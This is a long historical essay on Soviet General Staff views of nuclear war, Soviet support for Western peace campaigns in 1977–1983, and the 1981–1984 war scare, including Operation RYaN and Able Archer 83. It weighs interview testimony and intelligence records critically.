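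Hines's notes of December 1990 record Danilevich as saying that by 1981 the General Staff had firmly decided, on scientific grounds, that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic and counterproductive in military operations. No one has named a study behind that conclusion. Danilevich narrowed his claim in 1992, when Hines asked him how the General Staff had come to see that nuclear weapons had no military utility. He replied that it had never reached that view. He said it had decided that using them on a large scale was senseless, and had then looked for ways to use a few. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff for much of the 1980s, told Hines and colleagues nearly the opposite, that by the early 1970s even conservative generals saw no real military use for the weapons.

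### Climate, fallout and Castro

Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning after nuclear strikes would block sunlight and cool the Earth enough to ruin harvests. American scientists gave it that name in 1983. Tsygichko told Hines in 1990 that the Soviet General Staff had already studied the effects of a global nuclear war on climate and contamination in 1971 and 1972, and had found serious consequences for the whole northern hemisphere. He said a memorandum went to the Defence Ministry and the party's Central Committee, which ignored it.

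This claim has weak support. It rests on notes of what Tsygichko said after nuclear winter had become famous, and he plainly wanted credit for work that his superiors had suppressed. The date is also uncertain, since Hines, in a comment elsewhere in the volume, dates the studies of atmospheric effects to 1968 and 1972. Burr and Savranskaya also point out that Tsygichko did not mention fire, although smoke from fires causes the cooling in nuclear winter. His analysts may have been thinking of dust, or mainly of radioactive fallout.

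Danilevich's testimony makes an early discovery of nuclear winter harder to believe. He wrote the summary of the 1972 study, and Tsygichko himself said that officers at Danilevich's level understood nuclear effects very well. Yet Danilevich did not mention a change in the climate in either of his accounts of the 1972 results. When he brought up nuclear winter, he described it as a scare that "the scientists" had given the General Staff, and said that most military men distrusted such forecasts, though a large number believed them. An officer who had known of the same result since 1972 would probably not have put it that way. Most likely, Soviet analysts considered some atmospheric effects in the early 1970s but had no theory of nuclear winter.

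The evidence about fallout is considerably better. Tsygichko described what his model calculated, how the winds affected the result, and how the General Staff's operations directorate spent six months checking it. Danilevich separately recalled that planners first assumed fallout would drift only a little, and later learned that it travelled much further. He said that in the 1960s about 80 per cent of planned Soviet strikes were ground bursts, and that nobody had studied whether the fallout from America would reach the Soviet Union.

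Danilevich's story about Fidel Castro is probably also about fallout. He said that in the early 1980s Castro pressed Moscow to take a harder line against the United States, including possible nuclear strikes, and that the General Staff talked him out of it by describing the ecological consequences for Cuba of a Soviet attack on the United States. Florida is about 150 kilometres from Cuba, so strikes there could have harmed Cuba without any effect on the global climate.

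The story is on tape, but Danilevich is its only source. He did not say who briefed Castro, when, or whether he was there himself. Castro had urged Khrushchev in October 1962 to use nuclear weapons if the United States invaded Cuba, which makes the story plausible but also means Danilevich may have mixed up two episodes. If the story is accurate, Soviet officers privately warned an ally about nuclear war to stop him from wanting one. They were still using the warning to get their way, but it would be odd for them to choose an argument they thought was false when they could simply have refused him.

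### The argument that Moscow expected to win

Many people in Washington thought Soviet talk of catastrophe was meant for foreign audiences. The best-known case for this view was "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", which Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, published in *Commentary* in July 1977. The year before, he had led Team B, a panel of outside experts whom the Ford administration asked to reassess the intelligence on Soviet strategy. Pipes argued that Soviet doctrine aimed at victory and did not rest on deterrence. In the Soviet view, he wrote, the better-prepared country "could win and emerge a viable society". He drew heavily on Soviet military writings, and thought that a country that had survived enormous losses in two world wars would not define unacceptable damage as Americans did.

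Pipes warned against mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an opponent reasons as you do. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits Team B with exposing it at the CIA. But Burr and Savranskaya argue that the interviews do not support Pipes. They write that nobody in the leadership believed the official line that the country could survive.

The transcripts support Pipes more than that. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues in September 1992 that the General Staff had thought it could win a nuclear war by striking the Americans and then exploiting its general superiority, and that until the early 1980s it had accepted that survival was possible. In December he said that by the 1970s it had concluded there was "no chance in hell" of surviving. According to a summary of their conversation the day before, the realisation that nobody could win such a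 war came between 1985 and 1991. If the latest of these dates is right, Pipes described the General Staff of 1977 fairly well.

Tsygichko reported that different officers believed different things, which would explain some of the disagreement. The analysts, and the General Staff officers who read their work, expected catastrophe. Field commanders mostly did not, because their superiors kept the findings from them, and these commanders talked of attacking "to the thunder of nuclear strikes". According to Danilevich, Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the missile forces until 1985, was eager to push the button to the end. Tsygichko thought that Kulikov and Grechko, at the top, understood the danger but would not say so officially. He added that the General Staff had no working definition of victory. At most, planners hoped that some undamaged part of the country, perhaps in Siberia, could start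 again.

Pipes therefore described Soviet doctrine accurately but was too ready to treat it as the belief of the people in charge. The writings he relied on were also bound to mislead him, because Soviet officers wrote about nuclear war for other officers from whom the General Staff had withheld the worst results. The confidence in Soviet military literature was partly a product of this censorship. Malenkov's retreat in 1954 had misled foreign readers in a similar way. Pipes had not persuaded every senior American official, however. The former officials Hines interviewed, including the defence secretaries James Schlesinger and Harold Brown, generally thought that Soviet leaders were cautious and did not expect to win.

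### Why they prepared to fight it anyway

In the 1960s most Soviet missiles stood unfuelled, with their warheads stored separately. Danilevich said crews needed at least five hours to get them ready. An American attack would have destroyed many of them before then, so a Soviet government that waited might have had little left to fire. The military therefore planned for preemption, which means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike. Danilevich described the aim as stalling for as long as possible without being late. Fear could lead the generals to plan to strike first even if none of them wanted a war. American war plans also had a preemptive option.

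Preemption became less necessary in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union acquired missiles that it could launch within minutes and, later, satellites to detect an attack. Danilevich said that the General Staff dropped the option around 1980 and removed it from every study and exercise. But General Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeev from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, told Hines and colleagues that if Soviet forces had detected NATO preparing to launch in a European war, they would have wanted to hit its launchers first with nuclear weapons. The military may have kept planning for preemption, at least in Europe, after dropping it as policy. Hines concluded that the military preferred to strike first but was deeply pessimistic about being able to, and so prepared extensively to launch on warning or to retaliate.

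General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, cited this preparation as proof of fear. He told Hines and colleagues that a launch order reached every site in 13 seconds and that missiles could fire within 60 seconds, and asked why anyone would have spent billions of roubles on such a system without being afraid. Missiles that can fire within a minute are useful both to a country that expects to be attacked and to one planning a surprise attack, so an American analyst could not have told from the hardware alone which kind of country had built it.

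Soviet planners also had trouble judging what American missiles were for. Tsygichko took part in tests between 1964 and 1966 in which buried charges simulated nuclear explosions near missile silos. Explosions as far as a kilometre away could disable a silo. Satellite photographs then showed that American silos were close together and poorly protected. The General Staff assumed that the Americans "were not stupid" and had run similar tests, so it concluded that these missiles could not be meant to survive an attack and must be first-strike weapons. It responded by ordering missiles that could launch faster. But the same officers disagreed about whether anyone actually expected an attack in 1983.

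Fear of an American attack does not explain how many weapons the Soviet Union built. Danilevich gave two reasons for the build-up after 1975. The Soviet Union wanted to get ahead of the United States, a goal he said nobody had justified by carefully analysing what the weapons would do. Planners also prepared for the worst case because they remembered the German invasion of 1941. Tsygichko blamed self-interest. Officially admitting that nuclear war was unwinnable would have contradicted Marxist-Leninist doctrine, put the weapons industry's orders at risk and eliminated thousands of officers' posts. Kulikov could have had good career reasons to suppress the 1973 briefing even if he believed every figure in it.

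Brezhnev's fear may have made matters worse. Danilevich said that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions so much that he left them to the defence minister, who could ask for whatever forces he wanted. The political leaders could in principle have told the generals to stop, but by Danilevich's account they never took part in another such exercise after 1972 and "never really asked" what the planners were doing.

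The General Staff's fear of nuclear war also gave it a reason to hide that fear. Until the mid-1970s, Soviet doctrine threatened a full nuclear response to the use of even one nuclear weapon anywhere. Danilevich said the purpose was to frighten the Americans out of trying a limited nuclear war in Europe, which would have devastated Soviet territory and spared the United States. He doubted that Soviet leaders would have carried out the threat, and thought they would first have met to discuss what to do. But the threat could work only if Washington believed the Soviets were willing to fight, so greater fear of nuclear war gave them a stronger reason not to sound afraid when they spoke as soldiers.

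## Soviet support for Western peace campaigns, 1977–1983

While the General Staff hid its worst findings about nuclear war from Soviet commanders, other parts of the Soviet government worked to spread fear of nuclear war in the West. *What's Old Is New Again* cites a conservative American estimate from 1980 that active measures cost Moscow $3 billion. That sum covers far more than the peace campaigns, so it reveals little about how much money reached Western peace groups or what it achieved there.

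### The neutron bomb

In June 1977 the Washington Post reported that the United States planned to produce a neutron bomb, a small nuclear warhead that kills mainly by radiation and does less blast damage than other nuclear weapons. NATO wanted it to use against Soviet tanks in West Germany. Soviet propagandists called it the ultimate capitalist weapon because it killed people and spared property.

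Western officials disagreed about whether Moscow had started the protests that followed. In NATO's secret report *Communist Involvement in Current Campaigns Against the Political and Military Capability* (1982), the alliance's security services wrote that the Soviet Union had "demonstrably initiated" them. State Department analysts found in a September 1981 report, now in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1981), that Soviet media had criticised the weapon quickly but began a massive campaign only after a strong reaction in West Germany, where Egon Bahr, a leading Social Democrat, denounced the weapon in his party's weekly on 21 July. A CIA study described in InsideHook's *Inside a '$100 Million' Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* traces the earliest sustained propaganda to Moscow in early July. These accounts are compatible if Soviet journalists attacked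 the weapon from the start and the government made those attacks a priority once it saw an audience.

Opposing the neutron bomb became a very high priority for the Soviet Union in the summer of 1977. Between 25 July and 14 August, Soviet media gave it more attention than any other topic, according to an analysis in the CIA's *Meeting with HPSCI Staffer Loch Johnson, 16 February 1978* (1978). The World Peace Council announced a week of action around the anniversary of Hiroshima, and 28 communist parties published a joint appeal. Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer in Tokyo who defected in 1979, later testified in the House Intelligence Committee's *Soviet Active Measures* (1982) that KGB headquarters had told his station to get the phrase "neutron Carter" into Japanese newspapers so that papers elsewhere could repeat it. He said the station received three to five orders for active measures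 every day and carried out about a third of them, with varying success.

The campaign did best in the Netherlands. The Dutch Communist Party at first refused to sign the joint appeal, because its leader did not want to do Moscow's bidding again. After he lost power, the party set up a committee that included well-known non-communists, formed more than 300 local groups and collected 1.2 million signatures in a country of about 14 million people. NATO reported that officials of the Dutch campaign kept in close touch with the Soviet and East German embassies and that their contacts in Moscow included Mikhail Suslov, a member of the Politburo.

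President Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb in April 1978. This is the Western decision of these years that Soviet support most plausibly influenced. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, would accept the weapon only if another continental European country also took it, and the petition made it harder for the Dutch government to volunteer. But Carter himself disliked the weapon, and many signers would probably also have signed a petition from their churches.

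Moscow had much less success campaigning against cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly low to avoid radar. The State Department analysts in the Reagan Library file thought the missiles worried Soviet strategists more than the neutron bomb did. Soviet publicists repeatedly mentioned the two weapons together in 1977 and 1978, but could not get West Europeans to care about the missiles. Since the same organisations promoted both causes, the difference must have come mainly from the audience.

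If Soviet leaders did fear the neutron bomb, they did not fear it enough to give up tanks. Some West German Social Democrats were considering an offer to give up the bomb in return for cuts in Soviet tanks. In December 1977 Brezhnev instead proposed that both sides renounce neutron weapons. The analysts thought this proposal had the advantage of not exposing Moscow to demands for tank reductions.

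### The campaign against the new missiles

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983. NATO was responding to the SS-20, a new Soviet missile aimed at Europe and Asia, and offered to negotiate about both sides' missiles in the meantime. Shortly before the decision, the KGB in Denmark received a message saying that "a campaign must be conducted" to stop the deployment. The World Peace Council had already met in East Berlin that year and set up a committee to plan mass protests, chaired by the secretary general of the East German Peace Council. In September 1983 the US State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* still listed the NATO missiles as the principal target of such operations.

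The KGB message shows that Moscow was using the fear of these missiles. Like any order to campaign, it does not establish whether Moscow shared that fear.

In West Germany the main instrument was the Krefeld Appeal of November 1980, which asked the government to withdraw its consent to new American missiles and made no similar demand about the Soviet SS-20. About 800 people attended the meeting that adopted it, including politicians from non-communist parties, trade unionists and church members. By the organisers' count, about a million people had signed by August 1981. The German Peace Union, a front of the West German Communist Party, controlled the organising group. The Peace Union had to dismiss most of its staff in late 1989, when its money from East Germany stopped.

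East Germany also helped Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers who opposed the missiles. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, later said his service had helped fund the group. The members had their own objections to NATO strategy, which some had expressed before the group existed.

Forgery played a smaller part. An anonymous booklet titled *Holocaust Again for Europe*, supposedly published in London in October 1980, reached politicians, journalists and diplomats across Western Europe. It contained purported copies of top-secret American war plans. NATO called it a forgery but added that it drew on documents that an American serviceman had given the KGB in the mid-1960s. Part of its effect therefore depended on real American planning for nuclear war in Europe.

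The volume of Soviet peace propaganda also depended on political convenience. From 18 to 27 October 1981 the Soviet news agency TASS issued 40 statements on peace. On the 27th a Soviet submarine ran aground near a Swedish naval base, and over the next ten days TASS issued four. The grounding had made it awkward for Moscow to talk about peace in northern Europe, though the danger of nuclear war had not fallen by a similar amount.

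### A newspaper appeal in Denmark

One of these operations involved Arne Herløv Petersen, a Danish writer who for several years met secretly with Vladimir Merkulov, a KGB officer and second secretary at the Soviet embassy in Copenhagen. In 1981 the two men arranged for two Danish newspapers to publish an appeal asking the government and parliament to support a nuclear-free zone in the Nordic countries. A number of writers and artists signed it without knowing about Merkulov. According to NATO, Merkulov paid part of the expenses and afterwards gave Petersen considerable gifts.

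Denmark expelled Merkulov that autumn. The police arrested Petersen in November. He denied being a Soviet agent, and the authorities dropped the case without a trial.

The appeal appeared with respectable names under it, as Merkulov had planned, but there is little evidence that it changed anyone's opinion. The president of Finland had proposed a Nordic nuclear-free zone in 1963 and again in 1978, and the idea was already popular in Scandinavia. The signers presumably agreed with the text. But the operation's exposure gave opponents of the peace movement a scandal they could use for years.

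Investigators could also exaggerate Soviet control. The appeal was timed for a large peace conference in Aalborg in May 1981. NATO wrote that trade unions had only appeared to organise the conference, and that the Danish branch of a committee affiliated with the World Peace Council was the driving force. The Danish Peace Academy credits the unions and the pacifist poet Carl Scharnberg. The committee and the unions may both have taken part, but NATO's account gives little weight to the thousands of Danish trade unionists who had their own reasons to worry about nuclear war.

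### The search for foreign agents in the American freeze movement

In the United States the main campaign was for a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 between half a million and a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York. That October the journalist John Barron wrote in a Reader's Digest article, *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, that the freeze was a Soviet campaign to secure military superiority.

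Reagan made a similar charge at a press conference on 11 November. He said that most supporters were sincere, but that there was no question about foreign agents "sent to help instigate and help create and keep such a movement going" (transcript in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, 1982). When reporters asked for evidence the next day, his spokesman listed several government reports and magazine articles. A television correspondent checked the government reports and found no mention of the American freeze movement. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who saw the same intelligence as the president, said that no agency had ever suggested that Soviet influence was behind the movement.

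The House Intelligence Committee had already questioned officials about this in closed hearings in July. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, testified on Soviet propaganda worldwide, and Edward O'Malley, the FBI's head of intelligence, covered the United States. O'Malley said that the KGB secretly passed money to the American Communist Party and had asked its contacts in the peace movement to help plan demonstrations and distribute leaflets. But he would not attribute the large turnout in New York to communist groups, and Time's *The KGB* reported that he thought the KGB had not manipulated the American movement "significantly".

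When the committee released the testimony, its chairman, Edward Boland, said it provided "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate the nuclear freeze movement". A Wall Street Journal editorial, reproduced in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1983), objected that even the movement's severest critics did not credit communists with the turnout. The editors asked instead whether communists had diverted the protesters' attention from Soviet weapons. That was a better question than the one Reagan had raised, but he had said that foreign agents helped create the movement, and O'Malley's testimony did not support that claim. A White House aide still told colleagues that it did, by describing Reagan's remark as a "careful and limited statement" that there was influence.

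The best evidence that Soviet support had an effect is in the FBI's fuller assessment, which a Republican congressman published in the Congressional Record under the title *Young Releases FBI Report* (1983). The US Peace Council, the World Peace Council's American affiliate, had at least one seat on the executive committee for the New York demonstration. Its leaders, who were also Communist Party officials, wanted the rally to attack only American weapons. After a dispute, the committee compromised on an official call that addressed all nuclear governments but said the "primary focus" was on the United States.

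A Soviet-funded party argued for a particular change and got part of it, but the committee had another reason to focus on Washington, because Americans were demonstrating in New York to change their own government's policy. The FBI concluded that most attendees belonged to independent groups and had legitimate concerns, and that Moscow did not dominate the movement. It also warned that it could not measure how much Soviet efforts had influenced a movement that already wanted some of the same things.

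### How much difference Soviet support made

Soviet influence on the movement could have been large even if Moscow did not control it. Western governments had to answer to voters and the Soviet government did not, so even a protest against both sides' missiles put pressure mainly on NATO. NATO's analysts argued in 1982 that communist organisers could tolerate criticism of the SS-20 because the protests still obstructed the Western deployment. They also argued that the neutron bomb campaign had given later protesters a ready network of local groups and an audience that already knew the subject. A small minority of trained communist organisers could have a disproportionate effect on when people marched and which demands went on the posters.

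This argument shows how Moscow could benefit from protests it did not control, but not that it caused them. Lawrence Wittner's history of the worldwide movement, *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), argues that independent groups led it and that pro-Soviet organisations were marginal in most countries. The NATO report supports him in part. It was compiled by officials from security services whose job was to find subversion, yet it described Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament as neither communist nor a front. It also noted that a communist youth forum in Montreal in October 1981 drew far fewer people than a non-communist protest there on the same day.

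Many of the independent groups had become active for their own reasons. The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council, which started its campaign in 1977, thought the threat of nuclear war was growing, according to the Wilson Center. European Nuclear Disarmament, a network that grew out of an April 1980 appeal, wanted a nuclear-free Europe "from Poland to Portugal" and asked Moscow to stop deploying the SS-20.

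The Soviet authorities treated even-handed peace campaigns as a threat. In August 1979 Warsaw Pact countries closed their borders to a "peace caravan" that criticised both alliances, but a few weeks later they admitted a relay organised by Dutch communists that criticised only NATO. Around the end of 1982, Yuri Zhukov, the president of the Soviet Peace Committee, wrote to West European groups that Eastern peace organisations would boycott a conference in West Berlin. He complained that its organisers held both sides equally responsible and wanted both to withdraw their nuclear weapons from Europe. The boycott suggests that Soviet officials did not control the conference. In January 1983, a West German newspaper reported that East Germany had arrested twelve pacifists who had applied to attend.

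The campaign also failed in its main aim, which was to stop the missile deployment. In 1983, West German and British voters re-elected governments that supported it, and the first missiles arrived that November. The protests did help delay the Dutch government's final decision until 1985, but nobody has shown how much of that delay was due to Soviet money or advice.

### The Moscow Trust Group

In June 1982, eight days before the New York demonstration, eleven people in Moscow announced the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA. Its best-known founder was Sergei Batovrin, an artist, and several others were scientists. They avoided blaming either government and proposed exchanges between ordinary citizens, reasoning that governments could not disarm while their peoples distrusted each other.

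This was close to what official Soviet peace delegations said abroad, but the group had not asked the Party's permission. The KGB seized 88 of Batovrin's peace paintings, and in August the authorities confined him to a psychiatric hospital for about a month. In October 1983 a court sentenced another member, Oleg Radzinsky, to a year in a labour camp followed by five years of internal exile.

Western activists noticed the Trust Group. European Nuclear Disarmament published a special report on it in late 1982, which the Wilson Center's *Document Reader* lists alongside one on independent peace activists in Hungary. In May 1983, women connected with the protest camp at Greenham Common, a British base for cruise missiles, took Trust Group member Olga Medvedkova with them to a meeting with the official Soviet Peace Committee. The women campaigned for her when the authorities later prosecuted her.

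The repression of independent peace groups is good evidence that the Soviet government wanted peace activism only where it could direct it. It is weaker evidence of whether Soviet leaders feared nuclear war, because they suppressed independent groups of almost every kind.

### The physicians

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, founded in 1980, differed from both the World Peace Council and the Trust Group. Its leaders were two heart specialists, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Yevgeny Chazov, who was Brezhnev's doctor, a deputy health minister and, from 1982, a full member of the Party's Central Committee. Chazov could not have taken such a role without the Soviet leadership's approval. In 1973 he had signed a public letter by Soviet medical academicians attacking the dissident Andrei Sakharov. When the organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, the West German chancellor,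 Helmut Kohl, and other Western politicians objected because of this letter.

The group's central medical claim was that doctors could do almost nothing for the victims of a nuclear war. A single large bomb over a city would cause more cases of severe burns than a country's specialist wards could treat, and it would kill many of the doctors and destroy the hospitals. The group later added nuclear winter to its warnings. Readers could accept the medical argument without trusting Chazov. In 1983 the British Medical Association, which had no Soviet members, concluded that Britain's health service could not cope with the casualties from even a single one-megaton bomb.

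Moscow also allowed the physicians to make this argument to Soviet citizens. In June 1982 national television broadcast an hour-long discussion in which Lown, Chazov and four colleagues explained that medicine and civil defence could not protect people in a nuclear war. A government that wanted only to frighten Westerners had no need to air this at home, where it could damage morale. The broadcast is some evidence of the government's sincerity, though the broadcast also made it look open and peaceful to foreign audiences.

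The partnership limited what the organisation would talk about. Its leaders kept to the medical effects of nuclear war and avoided Soviet human rights, partly because Soviet doctors could not have stayed otherwise. Vladimir Brodsky, a doctor in the Trust Group, shared the physicians' fear of nuclear war but, unlike Chazov, had campaigned about it without permission. In August 1985, two months before the Nobel committee announced the prize, a Moscow court sentenced him to three years in a labour camp.

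## The Soviet war scare of 1981–1984 and how London and Washington read it

In the early 1980s, the KGB stations that campaigned against NATO's new missiles also had to look for signs that the West was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB called this programme RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Because the programme was secret, it is better evidence of what Soviet leaders believed than any peace appeal. However, they could have ordered the search without expecting an attack.

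### Operation RYaN

Accounts differ on when RYaN began. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), dates the KGB's collection plan to 1981. Nate Jones, in *Is the Possibility of a Third World War Real?* (2019), cites Ukrainian KGB files that document Andropov's secret announcement of the programme. But Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), points out that the heads of the Warsaw Pact intelligence services did not agree on how to cooperate until May 1982. Some KGB stations received their instructions and a list of indicators only in February 1983.

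The KGB assumed that no government could start a nuclear war without preparing for it, and that outsiders would be able to see some of the preparations. Miles writes that its officers had to watch Western capitals for signs such as unusually full car parks, officials leaving dinners abruptly, large blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. By 1986 the list had 292 signs, nearly all of which can have innocent causes. If each had a one in a hundred chance of appearing innocently on a given day, the KGB would have seen about three a day.

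The KGB also made it safer for its officers to send alarming reports than none at all. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London secretly working for British intelligence, later wrote that stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. His own station ignored the RYaN requests until it realised that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 it sent some reports that he later thought might have fed the hysteria. Headquarters could take such reports as confirmation and ask for more, which the Board called a self-reinforcing cycle.

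A second part of RYaN was a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. The KGB analysts who worked on it assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. According to the Board, the model was meant to show when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first might be justified. Miles doubts that anyone would have relied on it in 1983. That October, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had yet to be made. This is strong evidence that no computer raised an alarm that autumn, but it is weaker evidence about the human reporting, because officers abroad were already sending in what they saw.

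Andropov seems not to have expected a surprise attack. In July 1981, Miles recounts, he told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that Washington was preparing for war but did not want to start one. He thought the Americans wanted enough military superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. In June 1983 he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war might come through miscalculation. He had a reason to give an American this warning, but much less reason to reassure Mielke. He may have grown more worried between the two conversations, since NATO's new missiles were only months from deployment by the second.

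Some of the fear of those missiles rested on bad information. The Board notes that Warsaw Pact sources put the Pershing II's range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow from West Germany. The actual range was about 1,800 kilometres, which was too short.

### Able Archer 83

Relations were already very bad by the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In October the United States invaded Grenada.

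Each autumn NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised requesting and ordering nuclear strikes. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with a few nuclear strikes and then an all-out attack. British intelligence reported in March 1984, in a passage republished by the National Security Archive, that the 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones. NATO had changed its procedures and message formats. Staff also simulated moving forces from normal readiness to general alert, where earlier exercises had begun, so a Soviet listener would have heard the whole build-up. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was also told that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

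Miles writes that the National Security Council kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the Able Archer exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. He cites a 1989 interview with McFarlane, who was Reagan's national security adviser during the exercise. But McFarlane also told the Board, which was conducting its interviews that year, that he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer. The two statements are hard to reconcile.

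The best account of the Soviet response comes from Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe. In a January 1989 memorandum, reproduced in the *Editorial Note*, he described intercepted messages showing that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert on the evening of 2 November. Each regiment had to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied everywhere, that meant at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem. Perroots's analysts inferred that the crews were loading real weapons in a combination they had never carried before.

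A month later Perroots received another report that a Soviet air army in Poland had also gone on alert, with measures that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet air units had stopped routine flying as well, but the Americans did not notice for about a week, partly because 7 November was a Soviet holiday.

During the exercise, Perroots's commander asked him whether to raise the real alert level of American aircraft. Perroots thought the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer and advised waiting. He later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised had he known about the rest of the Soviet activity. This decision was the most dangerous moment in the episode, because if the commander had raised the alert level, Soviet officers who suspected that the exercise was a cover for war would have seen American aircraft preparing to fight.

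How to read the Soviet alert depends partly on when the exercise began. Some sources give 2–11 November, but the National Security Archive's *War Scare* (2017) rejects those dates, citing an American after-action report. Perroots remembered a start on 3 November, and Miles gives 7–11 November. If either Perroots or Miles is right, the alert began before the exercise, and the officers who ordered it must have been responding to preliminary messages or to what they expected NATO to do.

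### What London did with Gordievsky's warning

Gordievsky told his British handlers that Moscow was growing paranoid about Western behaviour, and about Able Archer in particular. He later described an urgent telegram that headquarters sent on 8 or 9 November, reporting that American bases were on alert, possibly to begin preparing for a first strike. Nobody has found this telegram. Gordievsky never believed in the threat, and he told his debriefers in 1985 that the war scare might have been a political ploy inside Moscow.

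He also knew nothing about the Soviet air alert, so his reporting and the American intercepts are independent evidence that parts of the Soviet government were behaving unusually that November. Either could be wrong about the reason without discrediting the other.

By March 1984 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for British ministers, had written a report on Soviet fears of a pre-emptive strike. On 26 March Margaret Thatcher's private secretary told the Defence Ministry that she wanted an early meeting about it, according to correspondence filed with Mottram's *Soviet Fears of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1984). Thatcher also asked for old American studies of how a nuclear war would begin on the ground. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union*, a catalogue entry for another document in the same file, she then approved a paper for Washington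 on confidence-building measures for nuclear command exercises, which are meant to keep one side from mistaking the other's exercises for war.

The paper committed Britain to very little. If Moscow was only pretending to be afraid, NATO would have lost almost nothing by making its exercises less alarming.

The British ambassador took the matter to Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, but American officials were unreceptive. The department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviets were running a propaganda campaign, and the officer who briefed Eagleburger told the Board that he had designed his account to "discourage the British". Some Americans treated the British warning as they had treated Moscow's, suspecting the Foreign Office of using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the missiles.

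The British analysts' report was still secret when Miles wrote, so it is uncertain how alarmed they were. He cites Gordon Barrass, a former member of the committee, who described the report as "even more sanguine" about Able Archer. Thatcher may have been more worried than the people who briefed her.

### The American estimate of May 1984

The American intelligence agencies first jointly assessed the scare six months after the exercise. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984) states that the analysts believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. They thought Moscow was talking about war mainly to discredit American policy and increase "peace" pressure on Western governments.

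The analysts held this view because the Soviet Union had not raised the readiness of its forces as a whole, its diplomats did not sound frightened, and Moscow had reacted mildly in March when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua. They accepted, however, that Soviet leaders had serious longer-term worries about the American arms build-up, and thought it quite possible that official propaganda had made the Soviet military and security services anxious.

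The weakest part of the estimate concerns Able Archer. The analysts argued that Moscow had alerted only some air units and so could not have thought a NATO attack possible. But they did not describe what a frightened government would have done instead. Some intelligence officials later told the Board that Soviet commanders might have been raising their readiness carefully to avoid increasing tension. The analysts also declared themselves confident while admitting that they lacked good information on what they most needed to know, which was the Soviet leadership's mindset, how it made policy, and how it interpreted American exercises.

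At a meeting summarised in the CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report*, most participants compared the Soviet war talk to earlier campaigns in which Moscow had used the theme for effect, but one strongly disagreed. In June, CIA director William Casey sent Reagan the memorandum in which he argued that costly military measures made the Soviet concern look more genuine. For example, the Soviet army had stopped lending its trucks for the harvest, and factories had switched from making tractors to making tanks.

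McFarlane remembered that Reagan found this "really scary". McFarlane was less convinced. He knew that an American first strike was preposterous, so he found it hard to believe that anyone in Moscow feared one. He also wondered why Soviet diplomats had not raised the matter in Washington. That was a fair question, but his first objection was a case of mirror-imaging, the error that Richard Pipes had accused the CIA of making. Pipes thought it had led Americans to underestimate Soviet aggressiveness, but here it led McFarlane to discount Soviet fear. A second estimate in August repeated the May judgement almost word for word.

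### Reagan's diary and McFarlane's memory

Reagan's own view is hard to establish. According to the December 1988 memorandum, McFarlane said the president thought Washington should ignore Soviet fear, whether it was paranoid or fabricated. He also said that neither Gordievsky's reports nor the war scare had caused Reagan's turn towards diplomacy. By McFarlane's account, Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, and his conciliatory speech of January 1984 was part of that plan.

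On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them, without being soft on them, that nobody intended to attack. He and Secretary of State George Shultz had just discussed setting up a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow.

In both accounts Reagan considers the Soviets paranoid, but in the diary he wants to reassure them, while in McFarlane's account he wants to pay no attention. The diary is the better evidence, because Reagan wrote it at the time. McFarlane was speaking five years later, in answer to a question about whether a Soviet spy had greatly influenced the president, and he may have wanted to play down that influence. But the diary entry does not mention Gordievsky or Able Archer, so it does not show that either changed Reagan's mind.

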